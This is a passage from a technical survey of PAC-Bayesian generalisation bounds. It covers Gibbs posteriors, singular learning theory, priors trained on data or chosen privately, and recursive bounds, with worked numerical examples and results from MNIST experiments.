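The same paper estimates how much prior mass a realistic guarantee needs. With 10,000 training examples, λ = 100,000 and ε = 0.001, if the prior gives rules with error below ε a total mass of e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44), then −ln Z is at most 200, which is 0.02 per example. A good guarantee therefore needs only a tiny share of the prior. This share is too small to measure by drawing networks from the prior and counting the good ones.

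### Wide minima and the choice of parameters

Many researchers believe, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997, that neural networks predict better when training ends in a "wide" or "flat" minimum, where moderate changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. The bound on Z gives this some support. If the low-error region is made up of several separate basins, π{r ≤ ε} is the sum of their prior masses, and the widest basins contribute most. But the bound depends on the basins only through this total, so a network drawn from a narrow basin also benefits from the wide ones.

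Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that width depends on the network's parameterisation. Suppose a network with positive weights a and b computes a·max(0, bx) and has training loss (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 100, b = 0.01 compute the same function. The second derivative of the loss with respect to b is 2a², so it is 2 at the first setting and 20,000 at the second. The curvature at a single point therefore cannot determine how well a network predicts.

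The KL divergence avoids part of this problem because it depends on the ratio of two densities. A one-to-one change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. If a basin is narrower in the new coordinates, the prior density there is correspondingly higher, so the basin's prior mass stays the same.

The two settings of a and b are in the same coordinates, so that argument does not cover them. But a Gibbs posterior's density relative to the prior depends only on a rule's training error, which is equal for all settings that compute the same function. Its KL divergence is therefore the same whether we treat the posterior as a distribution over weights or over functions. Other posteriors lack this property. With a standard normal prior on the weights and a Gaussian posterior centred on a single setting, the posterior's mean adds about 5,000 to the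 KL divergence at a = 100, b = 0.01, but only 1 at a = b = 1. The objection therefore still applies to Gaussian posteriors, which many certificates for neural networks use.

The prior is also a choice. A prior that is uniform in a weight θ is not uniform in θ³, and it generally gives a different value of Z from one that is.

### The curve of training error against λ

Z also has an exact expression in terms of training errors at lower values of λ. Write r̄(t) for the mean training error of the Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature t. The derivative of Z with respect to λ is −E_π[ r(h) exp(−λ r(h)) ]. Dividing by −Z gives the derivative of −ln Z, which is the mean of r under the Gibbs posterior, r̄(λ). At λ = 0, Z is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Integrating from there gives

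−ln Z = ∫₀^λ r̄(t) dt,

KL(ρ_λ‖π) = ∫₀^λ r̄(t) dt − λ r̄(λ).

−ln Z is the area under the curve of mean training error from 0 to λ. The KL divergence is the part of that area above the curve's final height. The curve never rises because its slope is minus the variance of r(h) under the posterior.

The integral is standard in statistical physics, and Bayesian statisticians use it to calculate marginal likelihoods, as in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019). Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026) use it in PAC-Bayesian bounds in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*. They credit a 2023 paper by Ujváry and colleagues with a similar idea. For the 100 rules at λ = 100, the area splits as follows.

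| Range of t | Area under the curve | Area below the final height, 0.111 | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 3.30 | 1.11 | 2.19 |
| 10 to 30 | 2.52 | 2.22 | 0.30 |
| 30 to 100 | 7.99 | 7.77 | 0.22 |
| Total | 13.81 | 11.10 | 2.71 |

The total agrees with the KL divergence of 2.71 found earlier. About four fifths of it comes from values of t below 10, where the ninety bad rules still have noticeable weight. The complexity term is thus small when the training error falls quickly as t rises from zero. Maurer and colleagues conclude that low training error at high temperature already indicates good generalisation at low temperature.

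The main term of the minimised basic bound, −(1/λ) ln Z, is the average height of the curve between 0 and λ, which is 0.138 here. In *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, Catoni (2007) uses the corresponding curve for the true risk to derive rates of convergence.

Because the curve never rises, a learner can bound the area under it from a few points. The values of r̄ at t = 0, 10 and 30 are 0.462, 0.181 and 0.117. Holding each value constant until the next point, and the last until t = 100, gives an upper bound of 10 × 0.462 + 20 × 0.181 + 70 × 0.117, or about 16.4. The KL divergence is then at most 5.3. This bound is about twice the true value, but calculating it does not require Z. For neural networks the mean errors are hard to calculate, and Maurer and colleagues approximate them with Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise.

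### Why a bound that uses only λ cannot detect random labels

The curve starts at the prior's mean training error, E_π r, and never rises above it. Its area is therefore at most λ E_π r, which gives

KL(ρ_λ‖π) ≤ λ E_π r.

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, derive this inequality without calculating Z. They add the KL divergences in the two directions. The logarithms of Z cancel, which leaves

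KL(ρ_λ‖π) + KL(π‖ρ_λ) = λ( E_π r − r̄(λ) ).

For the 100 rules at λ = 100, the right side is 35.1. The divergence in the bound is only 2.71 of this, and the reverse divergence is the rest.

Their method also covers training that stops before it reaches the Gibbs posterior. Suppose that training starts from the prior and moves at random by fixed transition rules that leave the Gibbs posterior unchanged. Let p_t be the distribution of the rule after time t. Then

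KL(p_t‖π) = KL(p_t‖ρ_λ) − λ E_{p_t} r − ln Z.

The divergence from a stationary distribution cannot grow over time, which Harel and colleagues call a generalised second law of thermodynamics. KL(p_t‖ρ_λ) is therefore at most its starting value, KL(π‖ρ_λ) = λ E_π r + ln Z. Substituting this bound cancels ln Z again and shows that KL(p_t‖π) is at most λ E_π r, regardless of training time or the number of weights in the network.

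On a balanced two-class problem, a network with random weights typically errs on about half the examples, whether the labels are true or random, so this simple bound on the KL divergence is about λ/2 in both cases. Substituting this into the square-root bound gives a correction of at least √(λ/(4n)), which reaches 1/2 at λ = n. Harel and colleagues therefore need λ to be at most of order n for a non-vacuous result.

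Better constants would not remove this limit. When the labels are fair coin flips, every rule has a true risk of 1/2. At large λ, a flexible enough network can still fit these labels almost perfectly, so a valid bound must add about 1/2 to the training error. If the correction depends only on λ, n and the prior's mean error, it must be just as large for true labels.

At smaller λ, the same inequality implies that the learner cannot fit random labels closely. Harel and colleagues note that noise in training therefore narrows the gap between training and test error without necessarily improving the test error. On data that no rule can predict, the training error stays high, so the user can see that learning has failed.

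### What the full area can detect

An artificial example shows how the area can separate true from random labels even when λ is far above n. Let n = 1000. The prior gives probability e^(−20) to one good rule, which always returns the true label. It spreads the rest over "lookup" rules, which label every possible input by an independent fair coin flip. Lookup rules have a true risk of 1/2, but for any given training set, some of them fit it perfectly.

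When the training inputs are distinct, the lookup rules contribute almost exactly ((1 + e^(−λ/n))/2)^n to Z, whatever the labels are. The good rule adds e^(−20) with true labels but a negligible amount with random labels, because it then errs on about half the examples. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean training error at λ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean training error at λ = 100 | under 0.0001 | 0.475 |
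| Mean training error at λ = 10,000 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| Area up to λ = 10,000 | 20.0 | 693.1 |
| Binary kl bound from the area | 0.027 | 0.50 |
| Binary kl bound from KL ≤ λ E_π r | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At λ = 10,000 the training errors with true and random labels are nearly the same, but they fall at very different values of λ. With true labels, the mean error drops from near 1/2 to near zero at about λ = 40, whereas with random labels it is still 0.27 at λ = 1000. Maurer and colleagues find the same kind of contrast in neural networks trained on images of digits.

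No prior fixed in advance can make the area small for typical random labels. Each rule errs independently on each example with probability 1/2, so the average of Z over random labels is exactly ((1 + e^(−λ/n))/2)^n for every prior. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln Z ≥ n ln( 2/(1 + e^(−λ/n)) ) − ln(1/δ).

As λ grows, the first term approaches n ln 2. Ignoring its logarithmic term, the binary kl bound for a perfect fit reaches 1/2 when the KL divergence is also n ln 2. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* proves more generally that if no rule in the class has low true risk, the rules with low training error have little total prior mass.

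The area can be small for true labels only if the prior gives extra mass to rules that fit them. If the prior consisted only of lookup rules, the area would be 693.1 for true labels too, so it could not be used to distinguish the two cases.

### Singular learning theory

For rules with continuous parameters, we can describe this prior mass by how fast it shrinks near the best fit. Let r_min be the lowest training error, and suppose that the prior mass of the rules within ε of it is roughly proportional to ε^ν for small ε. Setting the error level to r_min + 1/λ in the first bound of this section gives

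−ln Z ≤ λ r_min + ν ln λ + a constant.

The larger the exponent ν, the more each increase in λ adds to the complexity. In the usual case, with d parameters and a single minimum, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. The parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum then form an ellipsoid with axes proportional to √ε and volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so ν = d/2. With log loss and λ = n, this gives the penalty (d/2) ln n of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between statistical models.

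Statisticians call such models regular. In a singular model, different parameters can give the same predictions, or the loss can be flatter than quadratic in some directions. According to *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), models with hierarchical layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules are generally singular. Watanabe developed singular learning theory to calculate the exponent for these models, which is called the real log canonical threshold. Most papers write this exponent as λ, but we write it as ν because λ already denotes the inverse temperature.

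The difference appears even with a single parameter θ and a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1. At λ = 10,000, the losses θ² and θ⁴ give the following values.

| Loss | ν | Prior mass with loss below 1/λ | −ln Z | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ² | 1/2 | 1% | 4.73 | 4.23 |
| θ⁴ | 1/4 | 10% | 2.40 | 2.15 |

For θ², Z is very close to ½√(π/λ), where π is the number 3.14…, so −ln Z is about ½ ln λ + 0.12. For θ⁴, −ln Z is about ¼ ln λ + 0.10. Multiplying λ by 100 would add 2.30 to −ln Z for θ² and 1.15 for θ⁴.

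The new parameter φ = θ|θ| makes the flatter loss look regular, because θ⁴ = φ². But it also turns the uniform prior on θ into a density of 1/(4√|φ|), which is infinite at φ = 0. This extra prior mass near the minimum exactly offsets the steeper loss, so −ln Z is still 2.40.

With several parameters, the flat regions can intersect. Suppose both weights in the two-weight network now have a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1, and the loss is (ab)². The loss is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. About 5.6% of the prior has a loss below 0.0001, compared with 0.008% for the regular loss a² + b².

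In general, one calculates ν by changing variables until the loss is locally a product of even powers times a factor that never vanishes. If a variable w appears in the loss as w^(2k) and the change of variables multiplies the volume element by |w|^j, then w gives the candidate (j + 1)/(2k). The threshold ν is the smallest candidate, and its multiplicity m is the largest number of variables that attain it at the same point. For the loss (ab)², a and b each give 1/2, so ν = 1/2 and m = 2.

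*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) illustrates the change of variables with the loss (x² + y²)z², which is zero on the plane z = 0 and on the line x = y = 0. Setting y = xu turns the loss into x²z²(1 + u²) and multiplies the volume element by |x|. The variable x gives the candidate (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and z gives 1/2. Setting x = yu gives the same candidates by symmetry, so ν is the smaller value, 1/2. The plane determines the threshold because the loss increases in only one direction away from it, so more volume lies near the plane than near the line.

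For log loss and λ = n, Watanabe's theory gives, as *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) states it,

−ln Z = n r(θ₀) + ν ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability,

where θ₀ is a best parameter for the true distribution.

The area identity explains the logarithm. If −ln Z grows like λ r_min + ν ln λ, then its derivative, the mean training error, exceeds r_min by about ν/λ. *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) uses this relation to explain a method from the 2012 paper for estimating −ln Z at λ = n. At the lower value λ = n/ln n, the excess training loss summed over n examples is about n × ν ln n/n = ν ln n, which is the required penalty. A simulation at this one temperature therefore estimates −ln Z at λ = n to leading order without calculating ν.

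By the same relation, the excess training error in a regular model is about d/(2λ), which is small once λ is much larger than d. Harel and colleagues find in a linear regression example that if λ is also much smaller than n, their bound on the gap between training and test error is small too. A moderate λ can meet both conditions only if there are many more examples than parameters. A singular model can have a much smaller ν than d/2, which allows a wider range of λ.

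### A finite-sample bound

Watanabe's expansion describes a fixed model as n goes to infinity and gives no guarantee at a particular n. Wang and Yang combine it with a PAC-Bayesian argument to obtain one. Let θ* be a best parameter in the class, and let Δ(θ) = R(θ) − R(θ*) be the excess risk. For a random example, let u be the loss of θ minus the loss of θ*, so that u has mean Δ(θ). Wang and Yang assume that there are constants L and b such that, for every θ and every s between −1/(2b) and 1/(2b),

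E exp( s(u − Δ(θ)) ) ≤ exp( s² L Δ(θ)/2 ).

Under this condition, the loss difference u varies little when θ is nearly as good as θ*. We can then use a sample to compare the two parameters much more precisely than we can estimate the risk of either one.

Write a = λL/(2n), and fix λ so that λ/n is below both 2/L and 1/(2b). With probability at least 1 − δ, the Gibbs posterior satisfies

E Δ(θ) ≤ ( 2/((1 − a)λ) ) × [ −ln E_π exp( −(1 + a)λΔ(θ)/2 ) + ln(2/δ) ].

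The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula twice. One application bounds the posterior's excess risk by its excess training error and KL divergence. The Gibbs posterior minimises a weighted sum of those two terms, so replacing it there with any other distribution can only raise the bound. Wang and Yang choose a distribution that depends on the true excess risk and not on the sample. The second application bounds the excess training error of that distribution by its excess risk. The remaining integral no longer contains the training data, and singular learning theory turns the bracket into

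ν ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C,

where C does not depend on n. If λ is a fixed fraction of n, the bound therefore falls like (ln n)/n, which is much faster than 1/√n. Since ν never exceeds d/2, a singular model is never worse than a regular one in the coefficient of ln n.

For squared loss, Wang and Yang prove that the assumption holds with L = 32B² + 4σ² if predictions and the true function stay between −B and B and the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. For B = σ = 1, this gives L = 36 and requires λ < n/18. The factor in front of the bracket is smallest at λ = n/36, where it is 144/n. At this λ, a regular model with 100 parameters and a million examples has a bound of about 0.10 before adding the contribution from C, while the largest possible excess risk is 4. The bound explains a rate of learning, but it cannot serve as a risk certificate because it depends on unknown true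 risks.

The proof for the logistic loss establishes the condition only near the best predictor, but the theorem needs it for every rule to which the prior gives weight. The condition does extend to all such rules, with a larger L, because the paper also assumes that the network's outputs are bounded and that neither label is ever almost certain.

### Matrix completion and ReLU networks

Wang and Yang's first application is matrix completion, the problem of recovering a large matrix from noisy observations of some of its entries. A typical example is a table of users' ratings. Suppose the true d₁ × d₂ matrix has rank k, and the learner writes it as the product of a d₁ × H matrix and an H × d₂ matrix, with H larger than k. If d₁ is at least d₂ + H − k, the threshold is

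ν = ½ [ k(d₁ + d₂ − k) + (H − k)(d₂ − k) ].

The first product is the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank k. The second is the penalty for choosing H too large, and it does not depend on the long dimension d₁. The surplus columns of the long factor can take any values when the matching rows of the short factor are zero, because they then have no effect.

With 10,000 users, 20 items, k = 1 and H = 10, the coefficient of ln n is ν = 5,095. In BIC, the coefficient would be half the number of parameters, 50,100, which is about ten times as large.

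However, the constant can outweigh this gain. Wang and Yang's bound on it contains a term of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times another logarithm. In the example, H²(d₁ + d₂) is about a million, while ν ln n is about 59,000 for 100,000 observed ratings. Unless the unstated factor in that term is very small, the constant would dominate until ln n reached about 200, far beyond any real data set. The theorem gives the correct growth with n but does not show that the bound is small at realistic sample sizes.

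One of their formulas for matrices with more similar dimensions also has a sign error. For a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one, written as a product of two 2 × 2 matrices, it gives ν = 1.75. Near the true matrix, the loss behaves like the sum of three squares and a term (ab)². The thresholds of separate terms add, so the correct value is 3/2 + 1/2 = 2.

The second application is to networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero. Wang and Yang assume that a smaller ReLU network generates the data, apart from noise, and that the learner's network is large enough to contain it. They use a result by Nagayasu and Watanabe, which bounds ν by half the number of parameters in the smaller network. If the smaller network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, it has 61 parameters, so ν is at most 30.5. The same limit would apply even if the learner's network had two hidden layers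 of 1000 units each, with about a million parameters.

This would help explain why adding unnecessary weights need not harm prediction, but the theorem guarantees only that its constant does not depend on n. The constant may still grow with the size of the learner's network, as the corresponding term does for matrices. The result also requires that some small network represent the true function exactly, which is unlikely for natural images or text.

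## Choosing the prior, and how far the data may shape it

The KL divergence is small only if the prior already favours the rules that the learner will choose. To find the best prior, fix a learning method that turns each sample S into a posterior ρ_S. Write ρ̄ for the average of ρ_S over all possible samples of size n. For any prior π,

E_S KL(ρ_S‖π) = E_S KL(ρ_S‖ρ̄) + KL(ρ̄‖π).

Only the last term depends on the prior, and it is zero when π = ρ̄, so the average posterior is the prior with the lowest expected KL divergence. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, credit this idea to a 2003 paper by Langford and Blum.

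The other term is the mutual information I(h; S) between the sample and the chosen rule. It measures how strongly the choice depends on the sample, and no prior can remove it. Suppose a learner always returns a single rule from a class of 100, and over repeated samples it returns each of ten good rules a tenth of the time. With a uniform prior, the KL term is ln 100 = 4.61. With the average posterior as the prior, which is uniform on the ten good rules, the KL term is ln 10 = 2.30, which equals the mutual information.

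In continuous classes the mutual information can be large. Suppose a learner estimates d unknown means by averaging n observations with unit variance, then adds Gaussian noise of variance s² to each average. The mutual information is (d/2) ln(1 + 1/(ns²)), which is 0.35 per mean when s² = 1/n and grows without limit as s² shrinks. Even the best prior therefore gives no useful bound for a learner that returns its averages exactly.

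For a Gibbs posterior, the mutual information also appears in an exact formula for overfitting. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, prove that the expected gap between true and empirical risk is

( I(h; S) + E_S KL(ρ̄‖ρ_S) ) / λ.

The proof adds the divergences in both directions so that Z cancels, as in Harel and colleagues' inequality.

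The average posterior is the optimal prior for bounds that are linear in the KL divergence, such as the basic bound with fixed λ. For the square-root bound, it minimises an upper limit on the expected bound. The learner cannot compute it because it depends on the unknown data distribution, but there are several valid ways to approximate it, each with a drawback.

### A list of priors

The simplest way is to write down priors π_1, π_2, … in advance and give each a share p_i of the failure probability, with the shares summing to 1. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ and all i at once,

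kl( E_ρ r(h) ‖ E_ρ R(h) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π_i) + ln(1/p_i) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The learner may then use whichever prior gives the lowest bound, after adding ln(1/p_i) to the KL term. As *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* notes, using the mixture Σ p_i π_i as a single prior gives the same guarantee. The mixture's density is at least p_i π_i everywhere, so the KL divergence of ρ from the mixture is at most KL(ρ‖π_i) + ln(1/p_i).

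This works well for choosing the width of a Gaussian prior. For example, a model might have 1000 weights, a prior centred at zero, and a posterior with variance 0.01 per weight whose mean has squared length 10. A prior variance of 1 then gives a KL divergence of 1,813. If the learner can choose among the 20 variances 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the best is 1/64, which gives a KL divergence of 363. Allowing this choice adds only ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

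The same method loosens the bound far too much when it is used to choose the prior's centre. Allowing just two candidate values for each of the 1000 weights gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ priors, which adds ln 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 693 to the bound's complexity term.

### Splitting the sample

To choose the centre, the learner can train a prior π_1 on the first m examples and compute the bound on the other n − m. As *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states the result, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ,

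kl( E_ρ r_2(h) ‖ E_ρ R(h) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π_1) + ln(2√(n − m)/δ) ) / (n − m),

where r_2 is the empirical risk on the remaining examples. The posterior may still depend on all n. The survey of bandit bounds believes that Seeger was the first to use this technique.

Using part of the sample to choose the prior leaves a smaller denominator in the bound. With n = 1000, δ = 0.05 and an even split, the right-hand side falls only if the new KL divergence is more than 3.2 below half the old one. For a uniform prior on 100 rules, the old value is at most 4.61, so an even split cannot help unless it also lowers the empirical risk. For a neural network with a KL divergence in the thousands, an even split often helps a great deal.

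The two parts can also swap roles. In a scheme due to Zantedeschi and colleagues, described in *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025), each part trains a prior for a bound computed on the other. The result covers any mixture of the two posteriors. All the data then help to train priors and test posteriors, but each empirical risk is still computed on only one part.

### When a prior trained on data beats the average posterior

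One might see a trained prior as a substitute for the average posterior, useful only because the data distribution is unknown. Dziugaite and colleagues show that it can be better than the average posterior itself. Given the first m examples S_1, the best prior is the average of ρ_S over the remaining examples only. Its expected KL divergence is the conditional mutual information I(h; S | S_1). For their linear bound with λ = n, training the prior on S_1 lowers the expected bound when

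I(h; S)/n − I(h; S | S_1)/(n − m) > B + (ln(1/δ)/n) × m/(n − m),

where B is the expected error on the remaining examples minus the expected error on the whole sample. (The proposition in the paper prints n − m instead of n under ln(1/δ), but the proof gives n.)

The left side is positive only if the first examples influence the chosen rule more than the later ones do. This never happens with a learner that treats independent examples alike, such as a Gibbs posterior. By the chain rule, the mutual information is a sum of one term per example, each conditional on the earlier examples. For such a learner these terms never decrease, so the last n − m examples account for at least a fraction (n − m)/n of the total. Training the prior on data can still help a Gibbs posterior in practice, because the average posterior is unknown.

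Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method for neural networks, does not treat examples alike, because early steps often matter more than later ones. Dziugaite and colleagues model this with a linear classifier trained in one pass over 100 examples. Most of its inputs are noise, and its steps shrink in proportion to 1/t. The first 24 examples then contribute 98% of the variance that the data cause in the weights. They report that the bound exceeds 1 for every prior chosen without data, but is about 0.15 for the best prior given the first 24 examples. (The constants in the appendix include added noise of variance 4, for which its formula gives a lower limit of 0.32 instead of the stated 1.1. With variance 1 the formula gives 1.06, and the bound after 24 examples is about 0.10, so the conclusion survives.)

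They then tested real networks on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The posterior was a Gaussian centred at the weights SGD reached on all the data. The prior was a Gaussian centred at the weights from a second run on only a fraction α of the data. Both runs started from the same weights and began with the same examples in the same order. For all three combinations of network and data set, the best bound came from α > 0. On MNIST it was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best earlier published bound. Training to a lower error loosened the bound, probably because the extra steps moved the weights in ways that could not be predicted from the prior's share of the data.

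They also centred priors using fresh examples that the posterior never saw, to estimate how much knowing the data distribution would help. For α of 0.4 or more, the centres of these priors were no closer to the final weights than centres computed from the training data alone.

A separate experiment used posteriors trained by minimising the bound. For a network with 837,610 parameters on MNIST, a prior centred at the random starting weights gave a test error of 0.116 and a bound of 0.303. Training the prior on 70% of the data lowered the error to 0.022 and the bound to 0.031. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best posterior had an error of about 0.20 and a bound of 0.23, while ordinary training of the same network gave an error of about 0.16.

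### Priors defined by the unknown distribution

The prior may depend on the distribution of the data, since only dependence on the sample is forbidden. The difficulty is that the learner cannot calculate the KL divergence from such a prior. Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, found a way to bound it for Gibbs posteriors. Their prior has the same form as the posterior but uses the true risk:

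π*(h) ∝ π(h) exp(−λ R(h)).

Catoni had already used priors of this kind to prove bounds on excess risk.

Adding the divergences in both directions, as before, gives

KL(ρ_λ‖π*) ≤ λ [ E_{ρ_λ}( R(h) − r(h) ) + E_{π*}( r(h) − R(h) ) ].

Both terms on the right are gaps between true and empirical risk, so the square-root bound with prior π* applies to each. Write K for the KL divergence and L for ln(2√n/δ). Then

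K ≤ λ [ √((K + L)/(2n)) + √(L/(2n)) ].

Since K = (K + L) − L is a difference of two squares, we can divide both sides by √(K + L) + √L. This gives √(K + L) ≤ √L + λ/√(2n), and hence

K ≤ λ√(2L/n) + λ²/(2n).

Every term on the right-hand side is known. This value can replace the KL divergence in the binary kl bound with no further loss of confidence, because both steps rely on the same event.

With n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the KL divergence is 17 at λ = 100. This is larger than the 2.71 for the 100 rules with a uniform prior, but it would be the same for a network with a million weights. For λ below about 760, it is also lower than the λ/2 that Harel and colleagues' inequality gives when the prior's mean error is 1/2. Even with a perfect fit to the training data, the error bound is 0.47 at λ = 1000 and 0.89 at λ = 2000. Both this limit and Harel and colleagues' are the same for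 random labels as for true ones.

Other learners need other priors of this kind. In *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues centre a Gaussian prior at the algorithm's expected output and use the algorithm's stability to bound the KL divergence between posterior and prior. Suppose replacing one training example moves the weights by at most β, and the prior and posterior both have variance σ² per weight. The Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds a variance using the effect of changing single examples, then shows that the expected KL divergence is at most nβ²/(4σ²). This bound tends to zero if β shrinks like 1/n.

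### Private priors

The learner can also choose the prior from the whole sample, provided that no single example has much influence on it. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, make this precise with a condition originally designed to protect personal data. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If such a procedure chooses the prior π_S, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ,

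kl( E_ρ r(h) ‖ E_ρ R(h) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π_S) + ln(4√n/δ) ) / n + ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/δ)/(2n) ).

The proof compares the real situation with one in which the prior comes from an independent sample. Let k be n times the sum of the two ε terms. Privacy ensures that the probability of any event in the real situation, including a failure of the bound, is at most e^k times its probability in the independent case, plus δ/2. Applying the ordinary theorem with failure probability e^(−k)δ/2 therefore keeps the total failure probability at most δ.

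With n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, setting ε = 0.1 adds 9.7 to the complexity term, while ε = 1 adds 547, so useful values of ε are well below 1.

The learner can choose the prior privately by sampling from a Gibbs posterior. For losses between 0 and 1, a single draw at inverse temperature λ_1 is 2λ_1/n-private. The learner can use a small λ_1 for this draw, centre a Gaussian prior on it, and then use a much larger λ for the posterior. Substituting ε = 2λ_1/n gives a privacy penalty with terms in λ_1²/n and λ_1/√n, like the bound of Lever and colleagues. But this penalty depends on the prior's λ_1 and not on the posterior's λ. The posterior enters the bound through its actual KL divergence from the prior, which can be small on easy data.

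Exact draws from a Gibbs posterior are impractical for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy prove that a prior centred close enough to a private draw is also valid, though the bound is looser. They approximate the draws with noisy gradient descent, but they could not measure the error in this approximation, so they calculate their bounds by assuming that the algorithm had nearly converged.

In the MNIST experiment, setting λ_1 to 1,000 added about one percentage point to the bound. The results for larger values of λ in the posterior were as follows.

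| λ in the posterior | Test error | Bound with private prior | Bound of Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 1 |

The bound is lower with the private prior in every row, but it rises while the test error falls. Part of the rise may come from estimating the KL divergence, which becomes harder at large λ. On a synthetic problem with 50 examples and a small network, the private bound still followed the error at values of λ where the same network had begun to fit random labels.

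Later work weakens the conditions or simplifies the proof. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) obtains a bound with a privately chosen prior without comparing two samples. In *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, Maurer uses concentration of the log density of the learner's output distribution to derive bounds with data-dependent priors.

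### Updating the prior in stages

In Bayesian inference, the posterior from one batch of data becomes the prior for the next, and nothing is lost. Sample splitting allows the same updates, but the final bound depends only on the size of the last batch. It also treats a prior trained on ten examples like one trained on ten thousand. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, remove this defect by splitting the risk of the posterior into two parts:

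E_ρ R(h) = [ E_ρ R(h) − γ E_π R(h) ] + γ E_π R(h).

Suppose π depends only on the first batch. It is then a valid prior for bounding the bracket on the second batch. It is also a posterior relative to an earlier prior π_0 chosen without data. Because a posterior may depend on any of the data, the learner can bound E_π R(h) using both batches, including the one used to train π.

With more batches, the same step repeats. Let π_t be the distribution after batch t, B_t the bound on its risk, and 𝓔_t the bound on the bracket at that stage. Then

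B_t = 𝓔_t + γ_t B_{t−1}.

Stage t computes its bound on batch t and all later batches, with a failure probability of δ/T, where T is the number of stages. The coefficient γ_t may depend only on batches before t. On each example, the loss in the bracket takes one of the four values −γ, 0, 1 − γ and 1, so Wu and colleagues extend the split-kl inequality to losses with any finite number of values.

They tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each with 60,000 training images, and set γ = 1/2 throughout. The early batches were small, and the last always contained half the data. The "reference rule" method in the table, from Mhammedi and colleagues, uses the first half of the data to train both a prior and a single rule, then bounds the posterior's excess risk over that rule.

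| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion test error | Fashion bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior without data | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Prior trained on half | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Prior and reference rule | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

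With two stages, the recursive bound is looser than the bound that uses a reference rule, because it still includes half of a poor first bound. With eight stages on MNIST, the first bound is 0.612, but seven halvings reduce its contribution to 0.005. The last stage adds 0.074 to half of the previous bound of 0.166, so the final bound is 0.158, up to rounding.

The comparison is useful for judging the methods because all of them used similar networks and training. The bounds are weak for MNIST, where Dziugaite and colleagues reached 0.031 with a different setup.

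### The comparison with a held-out test

A learner who trains a prior on half the data could simply stop there and test it on the other half. The prior is independent of the test examples, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl( E_π r_2(h) ‖ E_π R(h) ) ≤ ln(1/δ)/(n − m),

where the learner draws a fresh rule from the prior for each test example. This bound has no KL divergence and no ln(2√(n − m)). The objection is that a PAC-Bayesian bound with a trained prior is a held-out test with unnecessary extra terms.

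The table compares the two for an even split and δ = 0.05. The prior has an error of 0.10 on the second half, and the updated posterior has a KL divergence of 5 from the prior.

| | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test of the prior | 0.136 | 0.104 |
| PAC-Bayesian bound, posterior equal to the prior | 0.157 | 0.107 |
| PAC-Bayesian bound, updated posterior, error still 0.10 | 0.177 | 0.109 |
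| Error the updated posterior needs to match the held-out test | 0.068 | 0.095 |

For the PAC-Bayesian bound to be as low as the held-out bound, the update has to remove about a third of the errors when there are 1,000 examples and about a twentieth when there are 60,000.

The recursive experiment allows a similar comparison with real networks. After seven of the eight stages on MNIST, the learner had used 30,000 images and its posterior had a test error of 0.099. If that posterior had the same error on the other 30,000 images, a held-out test on them would give a risk bound of about 0.103. Instead, the eighth stage used those images to lower the test error to 0.097, with a bound of 0.158. For someone who wants only a low bound, the held-out test is better here.

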